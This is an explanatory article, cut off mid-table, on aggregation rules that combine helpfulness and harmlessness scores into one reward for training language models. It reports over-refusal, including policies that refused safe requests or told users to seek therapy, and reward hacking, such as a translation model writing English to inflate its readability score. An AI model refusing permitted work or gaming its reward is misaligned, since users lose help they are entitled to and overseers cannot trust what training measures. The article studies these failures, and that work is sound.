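# Conjunctive, weighted and constrained rewards for balancing helpfulness and harmlessness in AI training

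## Helpfulness, harmlessness and the single number that training maximizes

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually finish a model's training with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the responses are scored, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers want responses to be helpful, meaning that they do what the user asked, and harmless, meaning that they neither do harm nor help anyone else do it. Most requests allow both. When a request doesn't, or doesn't fully, developers have to decide how much of one quality is worth how much of the other, because training maximizes a single number for each response, called the reward. They combine the scores into that number with a formula called an aggregation rule, which can add the scores up, require every score to pass, or maximize one score while holding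 another within a limit.

### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over all possible responses to a given prompt. A training step starts by sampling several responses from the policy for each prompt in a batch. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a reasoning model, describes steps of 32 questions with 16 responses each, or 512 responses in all.

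A model or program called a judge then scores every response during training. Some judges are ordinary code, such as a script that runs a submitted program against test cases. Others are general-purpose language models that mark a response against a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria. The classic judge is a reward model (or preference model), a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to give the preferred one a higher score. If it gives response X a score of r(X) and response Y a score of r(Y), the predicted probability that people prefer X is 1/(1 + e^(r(Y) − r(X))). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%.

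Where there are several scores, the aggregation rule now reduces them to one reward per response. What happens next depends on the algorithm. A common one, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

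Here rᵢ is the reward for response i, r̄ is the group's average and σᵣ is its standard deviation. The result, A, is the group-relative advantage. Suppose four responses to one prompt earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update raises the probability of the first two responses and lowers that of the last two, with the strongest push on the first and fourth. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move these probabilities. Current versions, such as the one in *MDP-GRPO* (2026), also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal.

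Multiplying the four rewards by ten, or adding five to each, doesn't change the advantages. So under this algorithm the absolute size of a reward doesn't matter, and an aggregation rule affects training only through how it ranks the responses to a prompt and the relative gaps between their rewards.

The objective also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the general objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. The divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the policy's own responses, where p is the probability the policy now gives a response and q is the probability the starting model gave it. A response that has become twice as likely contributes log 2, or about 0.69, before the multiplication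 by β. The penalty is very large for text to which the starting model gave almost no probability, which is why Wang and colleagues describe it as a guard against gibberish that happens to score well.

The penalty is often small. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* at 0.001. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not tie the policy to a fixed model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential study from the AI company Anthropic, also used 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, which kept the penalty below 0.1 points of reward. By the formula above, people would prefer a response that scores 0.1 points higher only about 52 or 53 times in 100. The team suspected the penalty might be unnecessary. A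 penalty this small can't be relied on to make up for a badly chosen aggregation rule.

The judge only approximates what developers want, which makes reward hacking possible, where training raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. DeepSeek saw this with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward climbed during training while the policy's performance on competitive programming problems fell. In the final training stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, the company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Bai and colleagues looked for the same effect by splitting their preference data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training scored the policy higher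 than the other model did. The gap may well understate the problem, since two models trained on similar data can share the same errors.

### Why the two goals conflict

Bai and colleagues collected two sets of preference data. For helpfulness, crowdworkers brought the model ordinary text tasks and picked the better of two responses at each turn. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response. The team then trained reward models on various mixtures of the two sets. A model trained on only one set did far worse than chance on the other, so it had learned nearly the opposite of the goal it wasn't trained on. This makes sense because a polite refusal is better than most responses to a request for help with a bank robbery, but worse than nearly all responses to a request for help with an essay.

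Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data could learn both, and larger models did so more easily. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, the smallest model (13 million parameters) lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while the largest (52 billion) lost 1.5%. They thought larger models might be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

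At an earlier stage of the project, however, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question. A user who expressed any displeasure at all might be told to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. The policy's scores support this, since they were at the extreme upper end of the comparison data for harmlessness but well inside the usual range for helpfulness. They attributed the imbalance to harmlessness being the easier goal. A policy that can recognize a harmful request and say "I can't answer that" already gets nearly all the available reward for harmlessness, whereas being useful takes skill at whatever the user needs. The data made the problem worse because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response each time, so the reward model was trained on many examples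 of what to avoid and very few of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request.

The team trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which by its own account only partly solved the problem. Although helpfulness came up more often during training, a flat refusal of a sensitive prompt still received close to the maximum reward. For later work, the team proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best response to a provocation, so that the policy could learn to explain the problem with a request or talk the user out of it.

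These results are from 2022 and the models are long obsolete, but researchers still measure this failure, called over-refusal, in which a model declines a request it could have answered safely. It is uncommon in everyday use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three openly downloadable models on 100,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and some of those refusals were probably right.

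Models do much worse on prompts near the line between safe and unsafe. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generated two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless but risky-sounding. Claude 3.5 handled 99.3% of the harmful prompts safely but refused about 32% of the harmless ones. Gemini 3 answered every harmless prompt but handled only 55.5% of the harmful ones safely. GPT-5 balanced the two better, handling 96.9% of the harmful prompts safely and refusing about 7% of the harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put the same 141 questions about protein design to 19 models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some of the questions concerned dangerous pathogens, so a refusal was not always a mistake. Grok 4.20 best separated the risky questions from the benign ones, yet it ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

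The strength of the trade-off is still disputed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models on instructions to a care robot and found no correlation between obeying harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones. Within a family of models, though, the more cautious versions tended to over-refuse more. Pooling models of very different ability probably hides the trade-off, since a weak model can make both kinds of mistake. Anthropic's releases also provide mixed evidence. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. It reported that Opus 5 combined high rates of harmless responses with some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model.

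A better model can evidently ease the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but training for harmlessness alone does not. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) found that such training typically makes models much less helpful.

### When one judge has to score both

Part of the problem arises in the reward model, before any rule combines the scores. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the data that Bai and colleagues had published. They trained each of six base models on the helpfulness data, on the harmlessness data and on both, with three random seeds for each combination. Then they tested which response each reward model scored higher. One of the tests, XSTest, contains prompts that a model should refuse and harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

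| Training data | Correct when refusal is right | Correct when answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The first two rows repeat the 2022 finding, since random guessing would get 50%. The third row matters most for training, because a reward model trained on both kinds of data still scored the wrong response higher on more than a third of the harmless but alarming prompts. A policy trained with that reward model would get more reward for refusing many of these questions than for answering them, and so would directly learn to over-refuse.

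Size helped in one of the two model families. The mixed reward model's validation accuracy was about six percentage points below the average of the two specialists at 135 million parameters, and about one point below at 1.7 billion. In the other family, built on the older GPT-2, the largest model lost about as much as the smallest model in the first family, so size alone does not explain the loss.

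Tanwar and Atanasova also measured retention, which they define as the mixed model's accuracy on the test items that at least one specialist got right. It averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. These figures are better than they sound, because when the two specialists give opposite verdicts, one of them must be correct, so retention is close to the mixed model's overall accuracy.

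Their analysis of the models' neurons is more informative. Roughly half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other, against about 30% by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the unshared ones lowered it by about a point or less. Copying in the shared neurons' activity from one specialist tended to move the mixed model's performance on harmlessness tasks in the opposite direction from copying it in from the other, but had almost no effect on helpfulness tasks. These results come from models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the judges that large developers can use, and the results of Bai and colleagues suggest that the interference shrinks with scale.

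A single judge for both goals therefore contains an unwritten aggregation rule that depends on the mix of its training data. Using separate judges makes the choice of rule explicit. DeepSeek trained two for *DeepSeek-R1*, a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. It then avoided most of the aggregation problem by assigning each general prompt to either the helpfulness set or the safety set and using only the matching judge for the preference score. This works for clear-cut requests, such as for an essay or for help robbing a bank. It works badly for dual-use questions, whose answers serve both innocent and criminal purposes. A response to such a question gets no credit for usefulness if the question is in the safety set, and none for caution if it is in the helpfulness set.

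### One question, three responses

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars with keyless entry. The user may be a worried owner, a journalist or someone planning a theft, and the wording would be the same in each case. The policy samples three responses. Response A is a full answer, detailed enough to help a thief. Response B is a flat refusal. Response C explains in general terms why these cars are vulnerable, leaves out the details a thief would need, and describes how owners can protect themselves.

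One judge scores each response for helpfulness (h) and another scores it for safety (s), both from 0 to 1. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Response | Helpfulness h | Safety s |
|---|---|---|
| A: full answer | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B: flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| C: general answer with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 0.8 |

From B to C to A, helpfulness rises and safety falls at each step, so the two scores alone do not determine how to rank the responses or which should earn the most reward. Without a ranking, there are no advantages to compute and nothing for the update to reinforce.

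## Weighted sums and the exchange rate they set

The simplest aggregation rule is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. With a weight of w on helpfulness, somewhere between 0 and 1, the reward for a response to the question about keyless cars is

$$R = w\,h + (1-w)\,s$$

Researchers call this linear scalarization. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), linear rules are "by far the most popular" choice for decision problems with several objectives.

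The weight w sets the exchange rate between helpfulness and safety. Each point of helpfulness adds w to the reward and each point of safety adds 1 − w, so a response that gains one point of helpfulness can lose w/(1 − w) points of safety and earn the same reward. At w = 0.5 the two trade one for one, and at w = 0.6 a point of helpfulness is worth 1.5 points of safety.

Going from the flat refusal (B) to the general answer (C) gains 0.5 points of helpfulness and loses 0.2 points of safety, or 0.4 points of safety per point of helpfulness. Going from C to the full answer (A) gains 0.4 points of helpfulness and loses 0.6 points of safety, or 1.5 points of safety per point of helpfulness. C scores highest when the exchange rate is between 0.4 and 1.5, which means w is between about 0.29 and 0.6. B scores highest below that range, and A scores highest above it.

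| Weight on helpfulness | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.76 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 | C |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.66 | A |

At w = 0.5, the group-relative advantages are −0.27 for A, −1.07 for B and +1.34 for C, so the update favors only C. At w = 0.7, C still has a positive advantage (+0.38) because B lowers the average. Once the policy stops producing B, C falls below the average of the remaining responses, and training starts to suppress C in favor of A.

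The behavior that training favors does not change in proportion to the weight. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.59 nearly doubles it, but C still scores highest. Raising it from 0.59 to 0.61 makes A score highest, and the safety of the favored response drops from 0.8 to 0.2. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a power plant, where doubling the reward for output need not double the output. They also object to the usual way of setting weights, in which engineers adjust them until the behavior looks acceptable. The engineers see only the trade-offs they happen to try, and they make a choice that belongs to whoever is responsible for the outcome.

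A sum also treats all responses with the same total alike. At w = 0.5, a response with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.5 gets 0.70, the same as C. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that the group-relative algorithm gives two such responses the same advantage.

### Responses that no weight selects

A response is Pareto-optimal if no other available response is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A, B and C all qualify. If the weights are positive, the response with the highest weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal, since any response that beat it on one score and at least matched it on the other would have a higher sum. But some Pareto-optimal responses never have the highest sum, whatever the weights.

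Suppose the policy produces D instead of C. D is a clumsy compromise that includes some details a thief would want and omits some advice an owner would want, and it scores 0.5 on both helpfulness and safety. D is Pareto-optimal because A is less safe and B is less helpful, but no weight gives it the highest reward. Its reward is 0.5 at every weight, which beats A only when w is below 0.375 and B only when w is above 0.556. Even at w = 0.47, where A and B tie, each has a reward of 0.58.

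On a graph with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other, all responses with the same reward lie on a straight line whose slope depends on w. The response with the highest reward is the last one this line touches as it slides outward. D sits in a dent between A and B, so the line always touches one of them after D. C sits on a bulge, so a line with the right slope touches it last. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives a smooth example of a bulge, in which responses run from y = 0 to y = 1 and the two rewards are 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². Equal weights select the middle response, which earns 0.75 on both.

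The general result comes from research on reinforcement learning with several objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrates it with a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with some of each. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies two sets of clients. If that site has too little of both minerals, no pair of prices makes it the most valuable, so the owner's preference can't be expressed as a weighted sum.

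However, a policy can give A half the time and B half the time, which averages 0.55 on helpfulness and 0.6 on safety, better than D on both. The same survey shows that for any point in a dent, some mixture of neighboring winners does at least as well on every objective on average. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) likewise concludes that linear weights can find every Pareto-optimal policy once policies may randomize. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for language models, assuming that the model can represent every distribution over responses and that training finds the maximum for each weighting.

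Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They argue that fixed weights provably miss parts of the trade-off, and that language models make this worse because the relation between their parameters and their scores is so irregular. The irregularity is real, but it mainly makes the best policy hard to find. A policy's average reward is still linear in its response probabilities, so a model that can mix A and B can beat D on average, however irregular that relation is. Lu and colleagues did get better results on math problems by changing the weights during training, though not in every setting. The improvement may have had more to do with another of their observations, that some objectives stop improving early but still take up a fixed share of the training signal.

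A weighted sum is also a poor way to get a mixture of A and B. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that a linear objective always has an optimum at a corner of the achievable set, which here means pure A or pure B. The even mixture does as well only at w = 0.47, and at that weight every other mixture does too, so the reward doesn't favor an even one.

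Whether this matters depends on what the developer cares about. Hayes and colleagues distinguish between valuing each outcome and then averaging, and averaging the outcomes and then valuing the result. Medical treatment calls for valuing each outcome first, since patients live with their own result and would object to a doctor who picked medicines at random. For the car question, the mixture gives a guide for thieves to half the people who ask and refuses the other half. If the safety score is proportional to expected harm, the mixture is still the better policy, with an average shortfall from perfect safety of 0.4 against 0.5 for D. If a response as unsafe as A is never acceptable, the mixture is worse than D despite its better average.

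### When the scores have different spreads

An exchange rate means little unless the developer knows what one point of each score stands for. Suppose the safety judge gives only scores between 0.8 and 1, so that A gets 0.84, B gets 1.0 and C gets 0.96. The safety scores have the same order and relative gaps as before, but at w = 0.5, A now wins with 0.92, against 0.78 for C and 0.55 for B. A weight of 0.5 on these scores is equivalent to 0.83 on the original ones. To make C win again, the developer would have to set w between about 0.07 and 0.23.

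Computing group-relative advantages does not fix this, because the algorithm adds the scores before dividing by the standard deviation of the total. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the scores are uncorrelated, the advantage's correlation with each score equals that score's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. In the paper's simulation, one reward had a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 5, for which the formula gives correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98. The first reward would have little effect on training, even though both had the same weight.

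They saw the same thing when they trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English, which earned a readability score of 0.99. A separate judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. Training on the plain sum still improved the translations of two other models.

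Their remedy, which *GDPO* (2026) also uses, is to divide each score by its own spread within the group before adding. With Llama and two other models, this gave better translations than the plain sum. In the car example, it would completely cancel the compression of the safety scale. The drawback is that the exchange rate now varies from prompt to prompt. If every response to a harmless question scores between 0.99 and 1.00 for safety, dividing by that tiny spread makes a difference of 0.01 count as much as a large difference in helpfulness.

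In extreme cases the nominal weight has no effect. If one term accounts for nearly all the spread in a group, multiplying it by ten also multiplies the standard deviation by ten, and the two cancel. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this for language-model agents given an extra reward at every step. Changing that reward's weight over a tenfold range made no consistent difference, and training collapsed every time.

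### Fitting the weights to a ranking

Developers can decide how certain responses should rank and solve for weights that produce that ranking, instead of choosing the weights directly. Ranking C first, B second and A last requires a w between 0.29 and 0.47. Mu, Helyar and colleagues did this at OpenAI with many more terms in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024).

They broke OpenAI's safety policy into simple statements that are true or false of a response, such as that it contains a short apology, refuses, or criticizes the user. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The total reward was a helpfulness score from an ordinary reward model plus a weighted sum of these probabilities:

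$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here φᵢ is the judgment on statement i and wᵢ is its weight. There were 18 to 23 such terms, depending on whether the right reaction to the prompt was to comply, to refuse briefly or to refuse with sympathy. To set the weights, the team generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by the policy's rules. For a request that called for refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. The fitting procedure penalized the weights whenever a better response didn't score at least one point higher in total reward than a worse one. Because it used the total, it adjusted for the scale of the helpfulness score. It ran in a couple of minutes on a laptop.

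The method also shows a way around the problem of response D. Some of its terms were probabilities that a response was "ideal", "less good" or "unacceptable". The team calculated these by multiplying the probabilities of several statements, which puts the "and" inside the terms. A sum of raw scores can't favor D, but a sum that includes a term for a particular combination of qualities can favor almost anything.

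Human evaluators compared the resulting policy with one trained only for helpfulness and one trained on human safety judgments. The F1 score below is the harmonic mean of the two rates.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

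The lead over the helpfulness-only policy was small, and the two scores had standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 points. The difference was much larger on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where 96% of responses from the policy with rule-based rewards were free of unsafe content, compared with 69% for the helpfulness-only policy. The policy trained on human data was safer, at over 99%, but it refused about 15% of safe requests in the main evaluation.

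The experiment does not isolate the effect of the sum, because the rule-based method also used different example responses and a different source of safety judgments. One variant comes closer by dropping the helpfulness score on safety-related prompts and keeping only the rule-based part. Its policy refused slightly more safe requests.

### Sums in current use

The models in that study are now old, but weighted sums are still common. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) notes that most studies of alignment with several objectives combine the rewards into one number, and it lists fixed linear sums among the standard methods.

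Rubrics lend themselves to sums. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. A judge marked each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward was the share of the total weight that the response had earned:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here cⱼ is the mark on criterion j. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, such as "The response avoids misinformation", had a weight of 0.9.

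A rubric with one pitfall and two criteria of each other kind has a total weight of 4.9. A response that contains misinformation but meets every other criterion scores 4.0/4.9, or 0.82. One that avoids misinformation but misses an important criterion and both optional ones scores 3.6/4.9, or 0.73. Success on some criteria can thus make up for failure on another, and policies can learn to exploit this compensation.

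Gunjal and colleagues found that training with these sums improved on the original model. They got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single overall rating. They concluded that fixed sums offer more control and are easier to interpret but "can be brittle". The overall rating avoids hand-picked weights, but it hides the exchange rate inside the judge again.

Other recent rewards are only partly sums. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that look up information before answering. The agents earned a reward for answering ordinary questions correctly. On harmful requests, an unsafe answer scored −1.5 and a safe one scored 1 to 4 for helpfulness, so helpfulness counted only if the answer was safe. The team then added a term for the search queries, worth +1 for a safe query and −3.5 for an unsafe one, and gave it a weight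 of 0.01.

The larger of the two models gave harmful answers to 15.6% of adversarial prompts, compared with 87.3% for an agent trained only to answer questions. Both answered 54.9% of trivia questions correctly. Without the query term, the harmful share was 23.8%, so the term seems to have mattered even with a weight of 0.01. This may be because the agent receives the query reward when it makes the query and the rest only at the end.

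The team also removed both the query term and the credit for helpfulness, so the reward on harmful requests depended only on safety. Harmful answers fell further, to 5.9%, but the average helpfulness of the safe answers fell from 2.60 to 1.81 on the four-point scale. A developer can use these figures to decide whether the extra helpfulness was worth the extra harm.

### The case for adding

A sum can reward partial progress. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code using a reward that summed seven components and gave 0.60 for passing every test. A small model rarely passes every test early in training. But a program in the right format that contains a syntax error earns 0.05, while one that runs and then fails a test earns at least 0.40, so training can favor the second even though neither is correct. When all the responses in a group score the same on one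 component, that component contributes nothing, but the responses can still differ on the others.

The same property lets a sum reflect severity. If every response to the car question were unsafe, a sum would still score a vague hint higher than equally helpful step-by-step instructions. This is useful when a policy starts out behaving badly and has to improve gradually.

A weighted sum also makes the trade between helpfulness and harmlessness explicit, at least when the scores are on comparable scales. With separate scores and a weight, a developer can calculate before training which of several sample responses the reward favors. Bai and colleagues instead had to infer from exaggerated refusals that their mix of data had overvalued harmlessness. Similarly, Mu and colleagues found that their first policy, trained on human safety data, refused every safe request in the evaluation because the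 data contained too few examples of refusals with low ratings.

If the scores are bounded, the choice of weight can even prevent helpfulness from making up for a large safety failure. When w is below 0.375, a response with a safety score of 0.2 can't beat one with a score of 0.8, even if the first is perfectly helpful and the second is useless. But a low w also makes small losses of safety harder to offset. At w = 0.3, a response has to gain more than 0.23 points of helpfulness to make up for losing 0.1 of safety, whether its safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9 or from 0.3 to 0.2. A developer might accept the first loss but never the second, and no fixed weight can express that preference.

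## All-or-nothing rewards for joint success

An all-or-nothing reward can express the preference that no fixed weight can. The developer sets a cutoff for each score, and a response earns 1 if every score reaches its cutoff and 0 otherwise:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i \ge \tau_i \text{ for every } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here sᵢ is the response's score on criterion i and τᵢ is the cutoff. Suppose a response is helpful enough and the safety cutoff is 0.25. Lowering its safety score from 1.0 to 0.9 then leaves the reward unchanged, while lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 removes the whole reward.

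Suppose both cutoffs are 0.5 for the question about keyless cars. The full answer (A) fails on safety, the flat refusal (B) fails on helpfulness, and the general answer (C) passes both, so only C earns a reward. The group-relative advantages are +1.41 for C and −0.71 for each of the others. Making A more helpful would not earn it a reward, because it would still fail on safety.

### Passing together and passing separately

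Each score yields a pass mark mᵢ, which is 1 if the score reaches its cutoff and 0 if it doesn't. The all-or-nothing reward is the product of these marks. Since it is always 0 or 1, its average is simply the share of responses that pass everything, so training on it raises the probability of joint success. A weighted sum of the same marks has a different average:

$$E\Big[\prod_i m_i\Big] = P(\text{all } m_i = 1) \qquad\qquad E\Big[\sum_i w_i m_i\Big] = \sum_i w_i\,P(m_i = 1)$$

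The expression on the right depends only on the separate pass rates, so its value is the same whether the passes fall on the same responses or on different ones.

Suppose one policy gives a helpful but unsafe response half the time and a safe but unhelpful response the other half. A second policy gives a response that is both helpful and safe half the time and one that is neither the other half. Under either policy, half the responses pass on helpfulness and half pass on safety, so a sum that gives each pass mark a weight of 0.5 averages 0.5 for both. Joint success, however, is 0% for the first policy and 50% for the second.

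The rule also favors D, the clumsy compromise that no weighted sum ranks above both A and B. D scores 0.5 on both helpfulness and safety, so with cutoffs of 0.5 it earns 1 every time, while an even mixture of A and B earns nothing. This suits a developer who thinks a response as unsafe as A is never acceptable.

When there are many criteria, their separate pass rates are a poor guide to how many responses pass all of them. If 90% of responses pass each of two criteria, between 80% and 90% pass both. With seven such criteria, between 30% and 90% pass all seven, or 48% if the passes are independent.

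### What the cutoffs decide

The developer no longer has to choose weights but has to choose cutoffs, which are just as open to dispute. In the car example, they determine which responses earn the reward:

| Helpfulness cutoff | Safety cutoff | Responses that earn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | C |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | B and C |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | A and C |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | None |

Only C earns the reward when the helpfulness cutoff is above 0.1 and at most 0.6, and the safety cutoff is above 0.2 and at most 0.8. These ranges are fairly wide, but a helpfulness cutoff set too low rewards refusals, and a safety cutoff set too high rewards no response, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

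Cutoffs, like weights, depend on the scale of the scores. If the safety scores are squeezed together as before, with A at 0.84 and C at 0.96, A passes a cutoff of 0.5, so the cutoff has to be raised to somewhere between those two scores. After that, the narrower spread doesn't matter, because a pass is worth the same however small the margin. When a judge marks a rubric, the wording of each criterion acts as a cutoff, so "mentions side effects" is easier to pass than "explains every serious side effect".

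Reducing scores to pass or fail discards information on both sides of the cutoff. Below it, a response with a safety score of 0.49 earns the same zero reward as a complete guide to theft with a score of 0, so training does not favor the milder failure. Above it, further improvement earns no extra reward. C and D earn the same reward, although C is better on both scores. A weighted sum would rank C higher at any weight. A developer can raise the cutoffs until only C passes, but then a policy that can so far produce only D earns nothing for it.

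### Meta's reward for avoiding harm and over-refusal

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward to reduce both unsafe responses and over-refusal. Its method, WaltzRL, developed mainly at Meta, trains two copies of the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One copy, the conversation agent, answers the user. The other, the feedback agent, judges whether the answer is unsafe and whether it is an over-refusal. If it finds either fault, it writes advice and the conversation agent tries again. The experiments allowed one revision, both in training and in use.

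The conversation agent earns a reward of 1 if its response is neither unsafe nor an over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. A classifier called WildGuard labels whether the response is harmful and whether it is a refusal. A refusal counts as an over-refusal only if the prompt came from the harmless part of the training set. The feedback agent earns most of its reward when it correctly identifies a fault and its advice turns the failing response into a passing one.

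The harmful part of the training set consisted of 10,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of attacks that try to trick a model into giving unsafe answers. The harmless part consisted of 10,000 prompts from OR-Bench, which sound risky but deserve an answer. Zhang and colleagues used half of each part to train the feedback agent alone and the other half to train both agents together. They then tested on separate prompts from the same two sources:

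| System | Unsafe responses to WildJailbreak attacks | Refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| Two agents, no training | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| One agent, trained with the same reward | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| Two agents, trained together | 4.6% | 9.9% |

Unsafe responses and over-refusal both fell substantially. Training a single agent with the same reward achieved about three quarters of the reduction in unsafe responses and nearly all of the reduction in over-refusal, so the second agent mattered mainly for safety. However, WildGuard scored the responses in both training and testing, so the policy may partly have learned to produce responses that WildGuard scores well.

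The experiments provide no evidence that the conjunctive reward was responsible for the results. Zhang and colleagues varied the feedback agent's reward, froze the conversation agent, and changed which conversation turns they trained on, but they never replaced the conversation agent's reward with a sum.

Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with an equally weighted sum of the two pass marks would probably have made little difference. On an attack prompt, no response can count as over-refusing, so every response gets that pass mark and the sum is exactly 1 higher than the all-or-nothing reward. The same is true on a harmless prompt unless a response is both a refusal and harmful, which should be rare. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward, so the extra 1 cancels out.

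The reward also measures helpfulness only by whether the model refuses, so a vague or evasive answer to a harmless prompt gets the same reward as an excellent one. In one example that Zhang and colleagues present as a success, a user asks for the advantages of downplaying environmental conservation, and the model refuses. After feedback, it surveys different perspectives and concludes that the issue is complex, which barely answers the question.

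The standard is even lower for attacks, where a flat refusal earns the full reward. If the car question were in the harmless set, B would earn 0 and C would earn 1. In the attack set both would earn 1, so the policy would have no incentive to offer the safe part of the answer. General ability still held up, with the trained model scoring 68.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 68.0% before training.

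### Rubrics with many criteria

The choice between a conjunction and a sum matters more when one response can fail several criteria at once. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on complicated instructions. Its benchmark, also from Meta, has 1,645 conversations, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria written by human experts. For example, the rubric for a request about hiking trails requires the response to recommend five to eight hikes, list them from shortest to longest, and give each time in hours and minutes.

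The team trained Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, with three rewards based on rubrics like these. A judge they had trained on human markings decided which criteria each response met. The all-or-nothing reward was 1 if the response met every criterion and 0 otherwise. The fractional reward was the share of criteria met. The hybrid reward was the average of the two. With seven criteria, each of the first six met adds about 0.07 to the hybrid reward, and the last adds about 0.57.

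The table gives the percentage of responses that met every criterion. The three categories are long single requests, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and instructions in the system prompt (the text a developer uses to set up a chatbot).

| Reward in training | Single requests | Carried over | System prompt | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
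| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

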